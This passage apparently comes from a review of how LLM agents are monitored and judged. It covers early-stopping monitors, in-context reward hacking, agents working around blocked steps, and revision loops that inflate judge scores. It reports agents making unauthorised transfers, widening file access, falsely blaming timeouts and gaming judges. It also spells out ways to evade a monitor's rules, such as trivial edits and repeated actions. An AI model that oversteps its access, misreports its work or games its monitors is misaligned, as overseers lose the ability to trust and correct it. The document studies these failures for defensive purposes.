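These results partly conflict with those of Sadhuka and colleagues, who found that a calibrated threshold on the raw score caught far fewer failures. Score quality may explain some of the difference. On HotPotQA, the raw-score threshold flagged only 12% of successful runs, although the limit was 40%. This could happen if the judge gave many runs the same few round numbers, because a threshold can't separate equal scores. Schirmer and colleagues used a critic that gives finer-grained probabilities.

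The two papers also give conflicting results for speed on MATH. In Sadhuka and colleagues' test with a limit of 30%, E-valuator ended failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. Schirmer and colleagues found that the simple thresholds flagged wrong answers about halfway through and that E-valuator flagged them much later. The two tests used different models and critics. Schirmer and colleagues also measured the delay only for failures that each monitor caught, which makes a monitor look slower if it also catches failures whose symptoms appear late.

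Improving the score made a larger difference than using a more sophisticated test. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the critic with Mistral-7B's own word probabilities, which require no extra computation, the share of wrong answers caught at a limit of about 30% dropped from over 90% to around 50%. A developer could reasonably start with a single calibrated threshold, put any remaining effort into improving the critic, and add a likelihood ratio only if it catches more failures on separate test runs.

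A developer can also set the simple threshold to limit missed failures instead of false alarms, but this causes more false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues write that E-valuator can't do this. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a developer could swap the two hypotheses, but the test would then recognise successful runs early instead of stopping failing ones early.

### What the guarantee covers

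The guaranteed rate is the share of successful runs that the monitor flags, so the developer can't work out from it alone what share of alarms are false. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the MATH problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of the successful runs and 50% of the failing ones for both models. Out of 1,000 problems, Haiku's runs would set off 90 false alarms and 50 correct ones, while Mistral's would set off 26 false alarms and 370 correct ones. About 64% of the alarms would be false for Haiku, compared with 7% for Mistral.

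Nor does the guarantee cover the benefit of intervening, which depends on the application, as Chen and colleagues note.

The false alarm rate is also an average over all kinds of task. Suppose 80% of successful runs are on easy tasks, where the monitor flags 2.5% of them, and 20% are on hard tasks, where it flags 40%. The overall rate is 10%. If users bring harder work and half of the successful runs are now on hard tasks, the rate rises to about 21% with no change to the agent or the threshold.

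The guarantees assume that no such shifts occur. E-valuator assumes that the calibration runs and future runs are independent draws from the same distribution. LeBet and the simple thresholds need only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new runs would not change the probability of any result. Chen and colleagues verified their proofs with the proof-checking program Lean, which guards against errors in the logic but can't establish that future runs will resemble the calibration runs.

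*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) argues that a stopping rule tuned on one dataset is unlikely to transfer to other models, datasets and token budgets. It proposes e-processes that need no calibration set. Such a test still makes an assumption about how the signal behaves when there is no reason to stop, and its false alarm rate is guaranteed only if that assumption holds.

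Using the score to steer the agent can by itself break exchangeability. An agent that can't see its score behaves as it did in the calibration runs until the first alarm, so the guarantee holds for that alarm. If the system then warns the agent and lets it continue, the rest of the run is unlike the calibration runs. The guarantee therefore suits a system that stops at the first alarm better than one that warns the agent repeatedly, like the critic that could interrupt three times per task. If the agent sees its score at every step, the guarantee may fail from the start, unless the agent also saw its scores in the calibration runs.

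Neither E-valuator's nor LeBet's experiments tested an agent trained on the score, but such an agent could easily avoid an alarm under LeBet's rules. The rule about repetition switches off permanently once the agent has repeated two actions in its first 50 steps, and listing the same folder three times may be enough. Another rule applies only while the agent has made fewer than three edits before its latest eight steps, so three trivial edits soon disable it.

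An agent that learned these tricks would set off fewer alarms in both successful and failing runs. The false alarm rate could stay within its guaranteed limit while the monitor stopped catching failures. A developer who expects gaming should watch the rate of missed failures at least as closely as the false alarm rate. Guaranteeing a limit on missed failures would not be enough, since that guarantee also depends on future failures looking like past ones.

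Recalibrating after every change to the agent restores the guarantee, provided that the agent sees the same feedback during calibration as it will in use. But if the system stops every flagged run, the developer never learns which of those runs would have succeeded, and so lacks the evidence needed to recalibrate. Letting a small random share of flagged runs continue would provide that evidence, much as Kiyani and colleagues' system asks for help at random to detect what it is missing.

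## Replanning that improves the feedback but causes harm

In the last three sections, a separate critic, controller or monitor decided when to interrupt an agent. Many agents also replan on their own when an action returns an error or something they published does badly. Such feedback can be accurate and still lead an agent to cause harm, if the easiest way to get better feedback has side effects that the feedback doesn't measure.

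*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term in-context reward hacking, defined in the first section, for cases like this. The model pursues an objective that may be only implicit, and the harm is a side effect. The paper identifies two processes that lead to in-context reward hacking: output refinement and policy refinement.

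### Output refinement: posts that drift

In output refinement, the agent revises its output based on how earlier versions performed. Pan and colleagues give the example of an agent meant to increase engagement on Twitter. It may retrieve its earlier tweets and make the next ones more controversial, which raises engagement but also toxicity. Toxicity can rise even if the agent doesn't aim for it, as long as toxic posts tend to attract more replies.

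A calculation with invented numbers shows how the drift builds up. Suppose the agent publishes five variations of a post in each round and starts the next round from the one with the most engagement. Engagement and toxicity are normally distributed across the variations, with a correlation of 0.3. The best of five has engagement 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on average, so its toxicity is on average 0.3 × 1.16 = 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. That difference is hard to notice, but if the variations spread equally widely in every round, the posts after ten rounds are on average 3.5 standard deviations more toxic than at the start. An agent that works out why some posts attract replies could reach that level in fewer rounds.

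A test on a fixed dataset gives the model an input and scores its output, so it covers only the first round. Pan and colleagues argue that such tests therefore can't capture the most harmful behaviour. They report in their conference slides that both output refinement and policy refinement increased with more rounds of feedback.

### Policy refinement: plans that remove an error

In policy refinement, the agent changes its course of action. An action fails, the agent replans, and the new plan removes the error by breaking a constraint that nobody stated. The parental leave summary from the first section can serve as an invented example:

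1. The agent tries to open the 2025 policy, and the document system returns "access denied".
2. The agent requests access, but nobody answers before the request expires.
3. The agent discovers that it can edit the folder's sharing settings, so it opens the folder to the whole company. The policy now loads without an error.
4. The agent writes an accurate summary, the judge gives it a 9, and the agent delivers it.

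Every signal in the loop improved, but the agent had changed the folder's sharing settings, and all employees can now read the salary records in it. Nobody had told the agent to leave those settings alone, because nobody expected that writing a summary would involve them. A better judge of summaries wouldn't catch this problem, because the summary itself is good.

An agent should find another way when an error comes from a broken tool, but not when it comes from someone deliberately restricting access. A rule that replans whenever an action fails treats both cases the same way.

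### Does it help to state the constraint?

Pan and colleagues found that neither better prompts nor larger models fixed the problem. They say prompts fall short because people may forget to state a safety constraint and models may not follow the ones they are given. Their study appeared in July 2024, so its models are now more than two years old. Newer experiments make it possible to examine these two reasons separately.

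*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a constraint disappears from an agent's context. In one task, an agent prepares to undo a faulty software release but must wait for the release owner's approval. Partway through, the system replaces the agent's history with a summary, as many systems do when a task runs long. The summary keeps the goal and the progress but omits the approval rule, and the agent then gains access to a tool that can undo the release.

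Across ten such tasks and five models, the agents took the forbidden action in 62% of 250 runs. When the rule stayed in their context, they took it in none of 250. On four of the tasks, Ying and colleagues also tested a summary that included the rule. The violation rate was 0%, compared with 87% for the summary without the rule, so shortening the context did not by itself cause violations.

This is good evidence that forgotten constraints are worth stating. It also means the 62% is mostly a failure of the system around the agent, because an agent that has lost the approval rule may reasonably think it should repair the release. In policy refinement, however, nobody has written down the relevant rule, so a developer can't preserve it.

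The second reason, that models may ignore a stated constraint, looks less serious in these ten tasks than in an earlier part of the same study. There, Ying and colleagues used six other tasks and varied whether the rule was in context, whether the forbidden action was possible, and how urgent the task was. When the action was possible, the agents broke the rule in 55% of runs if the rule was missing from context and in 9.3% (28 of 300) if it was included.

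The published totals imply that all 28 violations with the rule in context came from one task, in which the agent has to recover a lost research file. Agents broke the rule in 78 of this task's 200 runs, but never when the forbidden action was impossible. The action was possible and the rule was missing in only 50 runs, so at least 28 violations must have happened with the rule in context, which is the total for all six tasks combined. The action was possible and the rule was in context in another 50 runs, and agents broke the rule in 56% of these. The same arithmetic gives 10 violations in 10 runs for both deepseek-v4-flash and minimax-m2.7, 8 in 10 for gpt-5.6-luna, and none for the other two models.

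Ying and colleagues call the mechanism in this task "path exhaustion", which suggests that the agent runs out of approved ways to find the file. If so, this task is the closest of their 16 to policy refinement. Stating a rule seems to work well while the agent has an approved way to make progress, but some models abandon the rule when they have none left. One task with 50 relevant runs isn't enough to establish this, but it is a reason not to rely on the 0% result when an agent gets stuck.

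Urgency mattered less than the missing rule, but when the rule was missing and the action was possible, a more urgent task raised violations from 49% to 61%. Strong incentives can also be dangerous. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets. Their violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and most were at or above 25%. Some models later judged their own actions unethical, so a lack of ethical knowledge can't explain all the violations.

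### What current agents do at a blocked step

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well agents act and how well they hold back, using 263 pairs of tasks built in simulated environments. In one version of each pair, the agent should do the task. The other version has a single change, such as a missing tool or conflicting evidence, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. Across 17 models, agents handled 80.6% of the first kind correctly but only 59.1% of the second.

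Agents often failed to stop for reasons other than missing the problem. In tasks where the problem emerged only while the agent was working, a tool had already returned the decisive information in 74% of these failures. In one task, a user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out.

Other agents worked around the obstacle. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed a required check by using a different tool. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. An agent that treats every error as a reason to replan might respond to that failure by looking for the money in another account.

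Results were better when an essential tool plainly failed. In pairs where the model had completed the ordinary task, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 always stopped correctly, but DeepSeek V3.2 did so only 31% of the time. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, and models got both versions right in only 28% of pairs on average.

Being good at tasks didn't make a model good at stopping. Within each model, completing one version of a pair had almost no correlation with stopping correctly on the other. However, newer Claude and Gemini models stopped correctly more often than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively.

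Agents can also follow wrong feedback. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect software tests that they could not edit. Even recent models often changed their code to satisfy the tests when they should have defended a correct program. A later section covers agents that tamper with the tests themselves.

### When stopping is the right answer

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark in which stopping sometimes counts as success. Each task requires a chain of tool calls, and the benchmark makes a chosen tool fail. The fault can be temporary or permanent. It can be visible, as an error message, or hidden, as correctly formatted data that makes no sense.

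The agent should retry after a temporary fault and switch to an equivalent tool after a permanent one. But the simplest tasks have no substitute tool, so a permanent fault makes them impossible. The agent then succeeds if it stops and reports the problem, and fails if it goes on to call the tools that come after the broken one.

The table shows success rates on 100 of these simplest tasks, first without a fault and then with a permanent, visible one. Zhu and colleagues tested the fault with a standard prompt and with one that warned of tool failures and explained what to do.

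| Model | No fault | Permanent error, standard prompt | Permanent error, warning in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 9% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83% | 5% | 39% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66% | 1% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 6% | 21% |
| GLM-5.1 | 85% | 3% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 66% | 3% | 16% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 72% | 6% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 57% | 1% | 12% |

The results with the standard prompt probably make the agents look worse than they are. That prompt told them to complete every sub-task but did not tell them to stop after a permanent failure. An agent that reported the broken step and finished the rest would fail the test, even though some users would prefer that behavior. The second prompt told agents to stop if no tool could perform a required step. All eight models improved, but six still succeeded less than 30% of the time.

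When a direct substitute for the broken tool existed, the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 55% to 70% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 68% to 75%, so it did more than make agents give up sooner.

Hidden faults were harder for the models to handle. When a tool permanently returned nonsensical data and had no substitute, seven of the eight models succeeded on at most 12% of tasks, even with the warning, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 54%. A system that replans only after error messages would not react to such data.

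Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points on tasks without faults, but only 5 points in the rate of recovery from faults. The estimate is rough because it is based on so few models, from several developers. It supports Pan and colleagues' view that scale alone won't solve the problem, though it concerns recovery from faults in general, not harmful workarounds.

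ToolMaze also has a weakness when used for policy refinement. Its list of permanent errors includes breakdowns such as "Tool Not Found" and refusals such as "Access Forbidden", "Account Suspended" and "Unavailable For Legal Reasons". After any of these errors, the agent is supposed to use a substitute tool if one exists. This is harmless inside the benchmark, where every substitute is an approved tool, but an agent trained to score well on it could learn to treat refusals as breakdowns.

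### What a completion score rewards

Suppose a developer scored the impossible tasks only by whether the agent completed them. An agent that stopped and explained the problem would score zero, while one that invented the missing value and carried on might get full marks if the scoring program checked only that the final email was sent.

Replanning until a plan passes makes this worse, as in the first section's example of impossible tasks. Even if each new plan has a 5% chance of successfully faking completion, the system accepts a fake within ten attempts about 40% of the time.

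Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, use the term "compliance bias" for the incentive to proceed without justification. They cite a finding that graders for web agents gave zero to both an agent that abstained and one that leaked a user's credit card. Under such a score, an agent that attempts a task never scores lower than one that abstains. Companies create the same incentive when they track completion rates and the number of turns, since an agent that asks necessary questions looks worse on both.

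Rewarding agents for stopping is not enough either, because an agent can then earn points by doing nothing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian report that an agent that only gave empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. AgentAbstain avoids this by giving credit only when an agent handles both versions of a pair correctly, so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero. An agent that ignores the task and acts at random with probability q gets both right with probability q × (1 − q), which is at most 25%.

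The reason an agent gives for stopping also has to be true. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) describes dialogue agents whose constraints conflicted, so that no reply could satisfy all of them. Some falsely claimed that an outside obstacle, such as a service timeout, had stopped them. A developer who gives credit for stopping should therefore check the stated reason against the log, which shows whether a timeout occurred.

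Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose checks that run before each tool call. A check blocks the call if required information is missing, if the agent can't confirm something the action depends on, or if a high-impact action lacks explicit approval. The system then asks the user a specific question, runs one more verification step, or hands the task over. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, the checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, while usability in authorised scenarios was 75% to 92%. In the leave summary example, a check on changes to sharing settings would have stopped the third step, but only if the developer had listed such changes as high-impact.

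### Testing with more rounds of feedback

Pan and colleagues recommend testing agents over more feedback cycles, giving them unusual observations, and simulating several feedback loops.

Later work supports the first recommendation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a hidden way to find the solution and a memory that carried over between games. Three of the five models exploited the hidden method, often discovering it only after several games but then using it almost every time. A single-game test would have missed much of this. *Honesty to Subterfuge* likewise found that reflecting on earlier attempts in their context could be enough for GPT-4o and o1-preview, both released in 2024, to start gaming their tasks.

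Injected errors, one kind of unusual observation, show how an agent reacts to an error, but not how often it will cause harm in ordinary use. If a tool blocks the agent in 2% of runs and the agent responds with a violation half the time, harm occurs in 1% of runs. A developer needs real logs to find out how often the tool blocks the agent. Experimenters also decide how the environment responds. In a real company, someone might answer the access request from the earlier example, and the agent would then have no reason to change the sharing settings.

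Results from simulated environments also don't show how common this behaviour is outside them. Ying and colleagues cite reports of agents that got around isolation controls and reached unauthorised resources in evaluations and real deployments. The behaviour therefore isn't limited to their simulations, but these reports don't measure how often it occurs.

LLM graders are another source of error, especially if they read only the agent's final message. In 115 runs of *AgentAbstain*, the judge classified the agent's reply as a refusal although the agent had already done what it should have refused to do. The benchmark caught 98 of these because it also checked the log of tool calls for forbidden actions. *The Missing Boundary* uses fixed rules to check the state of the simulated system for violations, and an LLM judge agreed with them in all 500 runs of the ten-task comparison. Such rules can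 detect only the side effects their developers thought to include. In the leave example, a rule that checked only whether the agent had deleted or altered a document would not have detected the problem.

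## Revising until a language model judge approves

In the leave example from the previous section, the judge graded the summary correctly, and the damage happened elsewhere. A judge's grades can also become inaccurate because the agent keeps revising its work to suit the judge.

### Editing essays for a judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit 23 college application essays. (The study of tweets in the previous section was by a different Pan.) The same model was both author and judge, under different instructions. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 using a rubric and wrote a critique, and the author then revised the essay. Three human raters then scored each version using the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions from the same run.

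GPT-3.5's scores for the original essays were close to the human scores, so a developer who compared the two only on first drafts would have found nothing wrong. After the edits, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each version without the earlier drafts and critiques in its context. Those scores stayed close to the human ones. The same model with the same rubric scored the versions too high only when that history was included, so using an LLM as judge can't alone explain the inflation.

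In one published example of such edits, the judge's feedback on an essay about leading a school speaking team called for deeper reflection. The author added two sentences at the end about the importance of trust and how the experience had influenced the writer's leadership style, and the depth score rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned the same text, and the depth score fell to 8 and the details score from 9 to 7. A loop that stopped when depth first reached 9 would have kept a score that was high by chance.

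The experiment also varied whether the author and the judge could each see one or three earlier rounds. The gap between the judge's scores and human scores was clear when both saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger with three than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared context leads the author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. However, each setting had only 23 essays, so the experiment could have missed a real gap when the numbers differed.

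This gives some support to loops like Anthropic's, described in the first section, in which the grader has a separate context. But the judge that scored each essay in isolation never sent feedback to the author, so the study doesn't show whether a judge without the history would stay accurate if the author revised to please it.

The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores for its essays rose again in the later rounds. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are now about three years old. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) uses a similar design with a newer model and a task that has a correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converts a picture of a table into HTML, then revises it seven times using a judge's score and list of errors. Neither the model nor the judge is given the correct table, which the researchers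 use only afterwards to measure quality. The paper concludes that the judge's scores are an unreliable signal for improving the output on this task.

### Why a persuasive wrong answer can pass

Many judges receive an answer but no reference solution. Unless such a judge solves the problem independently, it can only assess whether the answer looks right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the effect of training a model on such judgments.

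Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each school mathematics problem and judged them itself. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Zhou compared the final answers with the correct ones, which the judge never saw.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
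| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |

The gap between acceptance and accuracy grew to about 74 percentage points. The judge accepted nearly all correct answers throughout, so an accepted answer had about a 28% chance of being correct before training and 21% afterwards. By then acceptance was almost uninformative, because 20% of all answers were correct. The wrong answers accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly structured, but contained arithmetic errors. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap did not grow.

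The gap follows from three rates:

gap = (1 − A) × F − A × M,

where A is the model's accuracy, F is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and M is the share of correct answers it rejects. The gap can't exceed 1 − A, so a model that is usually right leaves little room for it. Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without reasoning first. With reasoning, the model and its larger and smaller relatives got 76% to 88% of problems right, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. An agent that revises for a judge is therefore most exposed on tasks that it usually fails, which are also the tasks on which it revises most.

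Adding more judges did not solve the problem. After training, a panel of three models from different developers still accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average, even though all three had to approve an answer. Zhou attributes this to the judges all responding to how plausible an answer looks, so making an answer more plausible improves its chances with every judge at once.

A judge told to recompute the answer before deciding still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate, the rate fell to 1.2%, even though the candidate was visible the whole time. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it made a very small judge slightly worse because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong. It also requires an answer that can be matched exactly, which a leave summary doesn't have.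 For open-ended work, Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests first, but has not tried this.

### Outputs that deceive other judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before it scores is harder to fool. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then trained other models to get high scores from the smaller judges.

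When models were trained against judges that scored without reasoning, the training judge's scores kept rising while the reference judge's scores eventually fell. With reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose too, but one model had learned to refuse harmless requests and add text that led the judge to accept the refusal as correct. It did this in all 100 outputs the researchers inspected.

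The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as judge, this 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, but it still failed to detect it.

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on ordinary outputs poorly predicted how the resulting models would behave. On a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. The 14-billion-parameter judge led to models that the reference judge rated poorly, while the 4-billion-parameter judge led to models that deceived the reference judge.

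### What carries over to revision during use

Both studies concern training, which updates a model's weights many times. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, scores from the reference judge rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 training steps before they jumped. An agent that revises a draft five times is unlikely to discover such an elaborate trick from scratch.

But Zhou's judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers before any training, and choosing among several attempts is enough to exploit such errors. In a test without training, a small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and also judged them. With one program per problem, the judge approved about 47% of the programs, and 27% passed hidden tests. When the judge picked the program it judged best from each 16, it approved about 88% of its picks, but only 29% passed the tests. Replanning until a plan passes, as in the first section's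 calculation, selects plans in much the same way.

A critique gives the agent more information than selection does, because it describes what the judge rewards. The essay experiment suggests that a few rounds of critiques can be enough to inflate a score. If the agent's underlying model was trained using LLM judges, it may already have persuasive habits that also work on the developer's judge.

For agents, the typical persuasive error is a fluent report of something that didn't happen. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, describe trajectories that end with a polished confirmation although the booking failed. They evolved a judge's rubric using trajectories whose real outcomes they knew. On customer-service tasks, the share of failures that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. That is a reduction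 of a third, although they describe it as roughly half. The drop amounts to only three trajectories, so it could be due to chance.

Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes deserve the most attention because a false fail "merely costs a retry". That is true when the retry starts from scratch, but an agent that revises in response to a mistaken critique can spoil correct work (see the first section).

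### An optimiser that deleted the rubric

The loops described so far revise a single answer. In a self-improving agent, an LLM revises the agent's instructions, so any error in the score affects every later task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, by Vansh Wahi, reports on several months of running such loops on contract review, legal compliance and code quality.

In the code-quality work, a judge rated 54 directories of source code from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote the judge's prompt to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. In an early version, the optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the judge returned prose without any ratings. The software that read its output failed to parse this and filled in a 3 for every quality. Because most reference scores were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system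 promoted the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

In one case, an optimiser discovered that the language model judging an agent's explanations favoured certain keywords, so it told the agent to open every explanation with a paragraph full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's accuracy at finding defects did not change.

The natural response is to improve the judge. Wahi tried this for six rounds.

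| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (baseline) | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for similar leaks in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

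Changing the content of the rubric did not help. The last round kept the rubric's wording and changed only the order of the output, so that the judge no longer gave its score first. Wahi argues that when the judge had to score first, it committed to a number and then wrote an explanation to justify it. Wahi suggests that restricting what a judge can do works better than giving it advice.

The evidence for that lesson is weaker than it looks in the table. With 54 directories, the percentages correspond to 25, 24, 25, 24, 23 and 28 exact matches. The last round matched three more than the baseline and five more than the round before it. Even in the most favourable case, where every earlier match was kept, a standard test gives a p-value of 0.25 against the baseline and 0.06 against the previous round. The drop in average error also supports the lesson and may well be real, but each figure comes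 from a single run.

Engineers produced the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. For most of the benchmark, the table therefore shows how well one model agrees with another. Wahi reports that a prompt tuned on 15 directories matched the human scores on those 80% of the time, but matched the reference scores on all 54 only 51.9% of the time. The drop is consistent with overfitting, though the change from human to model labels could explain part of it.

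### Checks that the judge can't overrule

Wahi's answer, mentioned in the first section, is to let fixed checks overrule the judge. Every proposed change to the agent's prompt has to pass three gates in order:

1. Ordinary code checks the change. It may normally add at most one example and make at most two edits. It may not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and the new prompt must still work with the software and promise the same output format.
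2. A judge called the Teacher reads the change and grades it, for instance on whether it states a general rule or just memorises a test case.
3. The system applies the change and runs the agent on the training cases again. If the pass rate has dropped, the system undoes the change.

The system applies a change only if it passes the fixed checks and the Teacher then approves it. If the change fails the fixed checks, the system rejects it whatever the Teacher's verdict. After applying a change, the system keeps it only if the measured pass rate does not fall. This order also saves money, because the fixed checks cost almost nothing, while the Teacher uses thousands of tokens and a full rerun uses tens of millions.

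Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, the fixed checks and reruns stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the fixed checks and won the Teacher's approval but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This supports Wahi's view that a judge can't tell from reading a change how the agent will behave. But the 13 rejections don't show how many bad changes got through, and Wahi has no comparison with a loop that lacked the checks and reruns.

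The third gate can also be gamed. Its comparison of pass rates is fixed, but an LLM judge decides whether each case passes on the two contract suites with free-form output, and an LLM also compares the explanations in the compliance suites. A change that games that judge raises R and so satisfies the gate. The keyword paragraph raised the reasoning score in this way. Testing on cases that the optimiser has never seen wouldn't necessarily help, because the same keywords would raise the judge's scores there too. The rule that fixed checks overrule the judge restrains the Teacher, but the judge behind the pass rate still decides which cases pass.

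Wahi acknowledges a weakness in the second gate. When the Teacher rejects a change, the optimiser can revise it up to three times, with the earlier objections in memory. If the Teacher then accepts the change, the revisions may have improved it or only made it more acceptable to the Teacher.

Another safeguard is the canary, a test case that an agent can pass only by cheating. The idea came from a mistake in a set of 47 contract cases, one of which wrongly required the agent to report a single full stop as a serious violation. Agents that had found the answers in saved files passed all 47, which revealed the cheating. Without access to the files, the agent passed 68.1%. Developers could test a judge in a similar way by occasionally submitting a draft they know to be bad. If the judge starts to pass such drafts, its approval of the agent's work is less reliable.

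### Four warning signs

A system can leave the judge unrestricted and watch for signs that an agent is gaming it. *Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that assembles teams of agents and has a panel of judges assess their output. If the panel rejects the output, the software redesigns the team up to five times before asking a person. A detector looks for four signs that the redesigns are gaining the judges' approval without improving the work.

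| Warning sign | What the detector measures | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between judges | Entropy of their assessments | Below 0.3 |
| Calibration drift | Gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy over 50 evaluations | Above 0.15 |
| Score inflation | Rise in judges' scores relative to the rise that a separate reward model predicts | More than 1.5 times |
| Loss of diversity | Whether new teams converge on a few designs that judges like | No number given |

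At medium risk, the software logs a warning and switches to a different judge model. At high risk, it discards the round and repeats it with a new panel.

The first threshold seems to be reversed. The paper measures disagreement by the entropy H = −Σ p log p. If p is the share of judges who give each verdict, H is 0 when they all agree and rises as they split. Panels have at most five judges, so the lowest entropy a split verdict can have is 0.50, from a four-to-one split with natural logarithms. Flagging entropy below 0.3 would therefore catch every unanimous verdict and no split ones. The rule makes more sense if p is each judge's share of the total score, but then one judge on a panel of two would have to score the output about ten times as high as the other for it to be flagged.

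Disagreement among judges is also a weak sign of gaming, because the wrong answers in Zhou's study often convinced all three judges on the panel. For the same reason, switching judges probably would not help much.

Calibration drift is more promising because it compares the judge with real outcomes. But it needs those outcomes, and developers often use a judge because they don't have them. The check for score inflation fails if the reward model learns from the same judges' verdicts, because both numbers will then rise together and the ratio will look normal.

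Bhardwaj reports no test of whether the detector catches agents gaming the judges, and says only that the default thresholds are conservative, to limit false alarms. Bhardwaj did test a simplified version of the redesign loop on ten tasks. Average scores fell from 0.564 to 0.519 over three rounds, a change well within chance, and Bhardwaj calls this a negative preliminary result. The test measured whether the loop improves the work, so it provides no evidence about the thresholds.

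The detector also needs at least 50 evaluations. A single task goes through at most six rounds, which gives at most 30 evaluations even if each of five judges counts separately. The detector could therefore find a trend across many tasks, but not an agent gaming its judge on a single task.

### Can fixed checks be gamed?

An optimiser can't persuade a fixed check, but it may well learn one, although Wahi recommends fixed checks on the grounds that it can do neither. A fixed rule never changes, and Wahi's system gives the optimiser the exact reason for each rejection, which makes the rule easy to learn. Wahi concedes that the scan for forbidden instructions detects only the phrasings on its list, so a change that uses other words can pass.

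One of the fixed metrics in the compliance work is simple but can reward the wrong behaviour. The agent has to quote the part of a contract that breaks a policy. The metric divides the number of words that appear in both the agent's quotation and the reviewer's by the number that appear in at least one of them, and the agent passes at 0.5. Suppose the reviewer marked 40 words of a 70-word clause, and no word occurs twice. An agent that quotes only the 18 of those 40 words that matter scores 18/40, or 0.45, and fails. An agent that copies the whole clause scores 40/70, or 0.57, and passes. Wahi reports correct quotations that failed in this way. An agent that revised until it passed could learn to quote too much.

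Combining a fixed check with a judge doesn't remove the problem. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) studies how models in training game instructions that a program can verify. One remedy it tests gives a bonus for a high judge score, but only to answers that pass the fixed check. As with Wahi's gates, a high judge score can't make up for failing the check. The paper's own method, which needs no judge, did better on 10 of 11 measures for one model and 7 of 11 for another. The bonus generally raised the score for response quality, but the evaluation measured quality with the same prompt that the bonus used.

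A fixed check can also be wrong, like the incorrect software tests in *COBALT*, and an agent that revises its work to pass it will spoil correct work. Fixed checks are still valuable for conditions that code can state completely, such as a required output format, but they are much weaker as stand-ins for qualities like legal correctness.

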